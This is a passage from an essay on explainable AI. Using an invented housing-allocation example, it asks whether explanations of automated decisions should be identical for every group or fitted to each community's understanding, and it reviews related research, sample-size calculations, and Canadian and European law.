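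Okolo recommends designing explanations with the people who will use them, through workshops, interviews and trials run with local organizations. Researchers also need to consider differences in power within a community, including those based on age, caste, gender and religion, since the people who speak at a workshop may not represent everyone else. The paper makes an argument and gives practical steps, but it does not measure what users understand. Experiments that could do so have been rare. Peters and Carman cite a 2022 review by Okolo and colleagues, which found only three explainable AI papers that engaged with or involved communities in the Global South.

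### What a direct test would require

None of the experiments described above compared rules, concepts and points with one another, and none was designed to compare cultural groups. A direct test would present the same housing decisions in all three formats to people from at least two communities, each reading in their preferred language. Participants could predict a new decision, which would measure understanding. They could also find a false entry in a file and write a request to correct it, which would come closer to measuring the ability to act.

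Such a test would have to be large, because it looks for a difference between two gaps. Suppose about half of each group passes the test of understanding, and researchers want to know whether points narrow the gap between two groups compared with SHAP charts. With n people in each of the four combinations of group and format, the standard error of the change in the gap is about

√(4 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 1/√n

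A real change has to be about 2.8 standard errors for a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. To detect a narrowing of 10 percentage points, the researchers would need 784 people in each combination, or 3,136 in total. Comparing all three formats with SHAP charts would take 6,272 people. Kaufman and colleagues had about 73 people for each display. If they had split each of those groups evenly between two communities, they could have reliably detected only a change of about 46 points or more.

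## One explanation for everyone, or one fitted to each group?

Suppose Ruth and Teo apply to the invented city for supported housing with identical files. Neither can manage daily tasks, both live with relatives, and neither has anyone to confide in. Each gets four points on the city's four-item sheet, two short of the cutoff. They receive the same letter, which includes the line "Socially isolated: no".

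Ruth's community uses "isolated" much as social workers do, to mean someone who lacks close contact even if they live with others. She sees that the caseworker made a mistake, asks for a second interview, gains three points and gets a flat. In Teo's community, the nearest word means only that a person lives alone. Teo doesn't live alone, so he thinks the line is correct and does nothing.

These letters satisfy explanation invariance, because two people with the same record got the same text, but not epistemic accessibility, because only Ruth could use hers. The city could rewrite Teo's letter: "Our notes show that you have someone to talk to about your problems. If this is wrong, please tell us." Teo would then object too. But people with the same record would get different letters because of their group, and Ruth could complain that Teo's letter pointed out what to dispute while she had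 to work it out.

Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that a system can satisfy their first four axioms and still fail on accessibility. They want researchers to measure whether explanations "function equally" for all recipients. But they present all five axioms as minimum requirements, and three of them call for similar explanations across groups. In Teo's case, the city can make the letters work equally well only by writing different ones or by finding one letter that suits both readers.

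Whether such a letter exists depends on what the two groups understand. Write u₁(e) and u₂(e) for the shares of each group who would understand an explanation e, and P(e) for how often the city sends e to people with a given record. Invariance requires P to be the same for both groups, so the gap in understanding is

gap = Σ P(e) × [ u₁(e) − u₂(e) ]

If every available explanation works better for the first group, no choice of P closes the gap. If some work better for the first group and others for the second, a mixture can close it, but fewer people will understand than if each group got the explanation that suits it. Suppose one wording makes sense to 90 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second, and another does the reverse. If the city picks one of the two at random for each person, with equal odds, 60 percent of each group will understand their letter, compared with 90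 percent if it sends each group the wording that suits it.

The city could also print both wordings in every letter. Everyone would then get the same document, and at least 90 percent of each group could understand it if the extra length did no harm. This is practical for two communities but not for twenty.

### Keeping the reason and changing the words

The invariance formula doesn't specify what counts as an explanation. It makes more sense to treat the explanation as the reason for the result: the items that counted, their points, the total, the cutoff, and the correction that would change the result. Ruth's and Teo's letters can then give the same explanation in different words. Requiring the exact text to match would be absurd, because a city would then violate the condition by sending Polish speakers a letter in Polish.

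This permission needs limits, because different wording can hide unequal treatment. An employer could tell one candidate which experience was missing, send another a curt sentence, and call that tailoring. To check two versions of a letter, the city could ask readers of each version which entry decided the case, how many points it was worth and what evidence would change it. If the readers give different answers, the letters don't convey the same reason.

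The city should offer every version to every applicant instead of guessing from a surname which one they need. Ruth might prefer the plainer letter, and a retired social worker from Teo's community might prefer the official one.

Rewording works for "socially isolated" because people in both communities know what it is to have someone to talk to. It works less well when a concept depends on an institution the reader has never dealt with. The Yolŋu listeners who misunderstood "bail" could learn what it meant only after someone explained how the court's arrangement worked, and there is little time for that when a letter sets a short deadline. A translator also has to explain any concept that has no counterpart in the reader's language.

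Rewording an explanation doesn't help if the scoring sheet has no place for the applicant's situation. A bank can explain "no credit history" plainly enough for a member of a lending circle to understand why years of reliable payments earned no points, but the explanation doesn't change the score.

Trying to reword an item can also expose a problem with it. To write Teo's letter, the city has to decide whether "socially isolated" means living alone, having few visitors or having nobody to confide in. If caseworkers have been using different meanings, the city can't write an accurate letter in any language until they agree on one.

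### Using only concepts that everyone shares

The city could instead ask only questions that every community understands and that indicate need equally well in each. One letter would then suit everyone, but the city would lose whatever information the other questions provided.

An invented example shows how much that could be. The city wants to offer weekly visits to isolated people and has enough volunteers for everyone who qualifies. Half the people in each of two communities are isolated. In both communities, 60 percent of isolated people and 20 percent of the others answer yes to each of three questions. A fourth question, "Do you live alone?", gets a yes from 80 percent of isolated people and 30 percent of the others in the community with small households, but from only 40 and 10 percent in the community with large households. Answers to the four questions are independent among isolated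 people, and also among the others.

With all four questions, the most accurate rule is the same in both communities. It counts people as isolated if they answer yes to at least two of the shared questions, or if they answer yes to one and live alone. With only shared questions, the most accurate rule requires two yes answers, whether there are three questions or four. The last row of each block below assumes that the city has found a fourth shared question as good as the other three.

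| | Small households | Large households |
|---|---|---|
| **Isolated people identified** | | |
| Three shared questions and "lives alone" | 87.8% | 76.3% |
| Three shared questions | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Four shared questions | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| **All people classified correctly** | | |
| Three shared questions and "lives alone" | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Three shared questions | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| Four shared questions | 82.0% | 82.0% |

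Deleting "lives alone" closes a gap of 11.5 percentage points, but only by missing more isolated people in both communities. Even in the community with large households, the share identified falls from 76 to 65 percent. With the shorter questionnaire, fewer volunteers go to people who aren't isolated, but there are still more mistakes overall.

Replacing the question is much better than deleting it, but a suitable replacement is hard to find. The fourth shared question closes the gap, identifies more isolated people in large households than the original questionnaire did, and keeps overall accuracy about the same, although the results are slightly worse for people in small households.

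Dropping a question doesn't always reduce accuracy, because a question that predicts flawed records may mislead the city about actual need. In a concept bottleneck model, however, the remaining concepts may still contain the deleted information.

### Separate cutoffs, norms or items

A city that can't find enough shared questions could use a different cutoff for each group. On the earlier five-item isolation checklist, a cutoff of four ticks identified 48 percent of isolated people from small households and 21 percent from large ones. Lowering the cutoff to three ticks for people from large households would identify 54 percent of the isolated people in that group.

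Separate norms would compare each person with others in their own community, so six visits a week could count as few in one community and many in another. With separate items, the city might ask about living alone in one community and about hiding problems from the family in the other.

All of these keep information that a shared list would discard, but they change the reason for the decision as well as the wording of the explanation. Two people with three ticks each would get opposite decisions, and an honest letter would have to give their different communities as the reason. Popoola and Sheppard's definition rules this out because it excludes group membership from the features that can justify a different explanation.

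One objection is that separate scoring relies on stereotypes. It treats everyone in a group as typical of it, so members of the large-household community who live alone would get the lower cutoff too, while a lonely person from the other community who lives in a crowded house would not.

Many people also belong to more than one group. Morales, Crisosto and colleagues studied homeless people's answers to the VI-SPDAT housing questionnaire in two California counties (*Racial Equity Analysis of Fresno and Madera VI-SPDAT Data*, 2024). During the study period, the local agencies began letting clients name more than one race or ethnicity, and 41 percent of clients in the resulting data were multiracial, by far the largest category. A city with separate cutoffs would have to decide which one applied to each of these people, or let them choose, which would reward those who picked the lower cutoff.

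Discrimination law may determine whether explanations can differ by group. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests for people of different races or sexes. Other countries leave more room for different treatment. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the case about prison risk tools, the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada said that prison officials must stop assuming that treating everyone the same is fair. It also repeated an earlier case's warning that "identical treatment may frequently produce serious inequality".

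The majority was interpreting a statute that requires the prison service to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people. It ordered only reasonable steps to check the tools, not separate cutoffs. The service had already stopped using some other tools for Indigenous prisoners after studying them, so it was using different tools for different groups based on evidence. The judgment therefore gives a city a reason to check whether equal treatment is working, but does not direct it to score people by ethnicity if equal treatment isn't working.

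I would use separate cutoffs only as a last resort, after the city has tried to find a better question to ask everyone.

### Writing questions with the people they describe

Finding a good fourth question requires knowing what isolation looks like in a house of nine. In *Ameliorating Algorithmic Bias, or Why Explainable AI Needs Feminist Philosophy*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that experts in explainable AI face the same difficulty when they look for bias. They say technical specialists need help from others to detect and interpret bias, because detection requires interpretive resources, including deep knowledge of how society treats marginalized groups. In their view, these resources come in practice only from actively involving a diverse range of people.

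Huang and colleagues trained a small hiring model on 120 invented applications with five facts about each candidate: teamwork skills, experience, willingness to work night shifts, gender and race. SHAP showed that willingness to work night shifts and experience mattered most, while gender and race had average weights near zero. A technical team would probably report no serious bias. It could justify dismissing the small weights because a second model, trained on data with no gender or race bias, also produced some. Huang and colleagues consider this conclusion unreliable.

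A single explanation for everyone could hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose gender changes the scores of six mothers returning to work by 0.5 each and has no effect on the other 114 candidates. The average effect is 6 × 0.5 / 120 = 0.025, which looks like noise. Someone who knows how employers treat returning mothers would think to check those six separately. They might also ask whether the job really requires night shifts, which a list of weights can't show.

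Outsiders can detect some bias without such help, so Huang and colleagues go too far if they mean otherwise. The Chicago researchers who compared Apgar scores with blood tests used an ordinary statistical method to find evidence of bias in the color item. Analysts can also check every item on a questionnaire for unequal results without suspecting any in advance. But they can compare only the groups they have recorded, and they can't check a question that nobody wrote. The argument for such help is therefore strongest when concepts are missing.

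Several American communities have tried to put this kind of knowledge into their housing questionnaires. OrgCode, which developed the VI-SPDAT, no longer supports it and has asked local agencies to create replacements. In Fresno and Madera counties, researchers designed a new tool with input from local agencies and people who had experienced homelessness. Respondents report whether they have a health problem that has worsened or gone untreated while they were homeless, rather than disclosing a diagnosis. The question about where someone slept last night now includes substandard housing and hotels, to identify people whose homelessness is easy to overlook.

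Another new question is whether people who need help with things like bathing, shopping or managing money get it. This comes close to the shared question the invented city needs. A neglected person in a crowded home and a person living alone can both truthfully answer no, and the interviewer doesn't have to infer anything from household size. A different question, whether people feel comfortable discussing their health with their doctor, is less successful because someone without a doctor can't easily answer it.

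It is unclear how much difference the new questions make. Morales and colleagues tested only the old questionnaire, using answers from 1,369 single adults. People of color answered "no" more often to most of the questions about risk and health, and the researchers conclude that these answers pushed them toward less intensive housing help. But the differences in recommended housing were not statistically significant. Chance alone would produce differences at least that large about half the time, whether white clients are compared with everyone else or the separate groups are compared with each other.

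A network of homelessness agencies in Oregon developed its own replacement in 2022. Portland State University's homelessness research center, HRAC, lists an evaluation of the replacement as complete, but the project summary gives no results. There is a good argument for involving the people a questionnaire describes, but these two projects don't yet provide evidence that doing so makes the scores fairer.

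Better questions also can't solve every problem they reveal. Fahimi and colleagues borrow the philosopher Nancy Fraser's distinction between recognition, which means acknowledging people's different identities, and redistribution, which concerns material resources. Austria's employment service recorded only two genders although Austrian law recognizes others, and it could fix that by changing its data. A new question about help at home would let the city recognize Teo's need. But if the city still has only forty flats, giving one to Teo means someone else won't get one. Fahimi and colleagues add that explanations can expose bias only if people receive them and have the resources to act on them.

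Whoever writes the questions, the city should test them for measurement invariance before using them. It could arrange long interviews with a sample from each community, conducted by people who know that community well, and identify those who are equally isolated. It could then compare how often they meet each item. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between shares p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of equally isolated people it needs from each community is roughly

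n = 7.84 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For an item like "lives alone", with shares of 80 and 40 percent, the required sample is about 20 people from each community. For shares of 60 and 50 percent, it is about 385. A small pilot study can therefore catch the worst questions, but subtler faults will show up only as more records accumulate. In Ewert's case, the judges accepted that testing the prison tools would be difficult but found it feasible.

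### What European law requires

European data protection law already requires some explanations to be understandable. The leading case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet the information the customer later received indicated very good credit. Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that it gave certain social and demographic facts equal weight.

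The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people in this position have a right to a concise, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A company can't meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail. According to the court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed with different data.

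The ruling therefore requires explanations to be both faithful and understandable, which suits some methods better than others. A short points sheet can be both, and the city can easily add that a tick for "socially isolated" would have raised the total from four to seven. An anchor is concise, but it doesn't show what would have changed the decision. If a concept model uses hundreds of concepts, a faithful list of them may be too long to count as concise.

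The judges' reasoning also favors Teo. They held that the right exists mainly to let people express their views on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't fully do without understanding the reasons. Wording is also meant to vary with the reader, since the regulation calls for particular care with information addressed to children. A city probably couldn't defend Teo's letter by pointing out that Ruth got the same one. But the dispute was about missing and apparently false information, not a reader who lacked a concept, so it is unclear how far an organization must go to help such a reader.

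The right belongs to each individual, so it doesn't require organizations to compare how well different groups understand their letters. The case also concerned decisions based solely on automated processing, so the ruling might not apply to a city whose caseworkers genuinely make the decisions.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions in which people also take part. It formally took effect on August 2, 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain for now because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. In July 2026, the European Union moved these and the other main rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

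Systems already on the market before the postponed rules take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. Public authorities must bring their systems into compliance by August 2, 2030, even if the design doesn't change. A city that bought its housing model in 2026 could therefore argue that it owes applicants no explanation under Article 86 until then, although data protection law might still require one. A points sheet with rules written entirely by people may not count as an AI system under the Act.

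The July amendment makes it easier to test questions across groups. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organizations that develop or use AI systems outside the high-risk category may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain kinds of bias. They must follow safeguards, and the new provision doesn't require them to run such tests.
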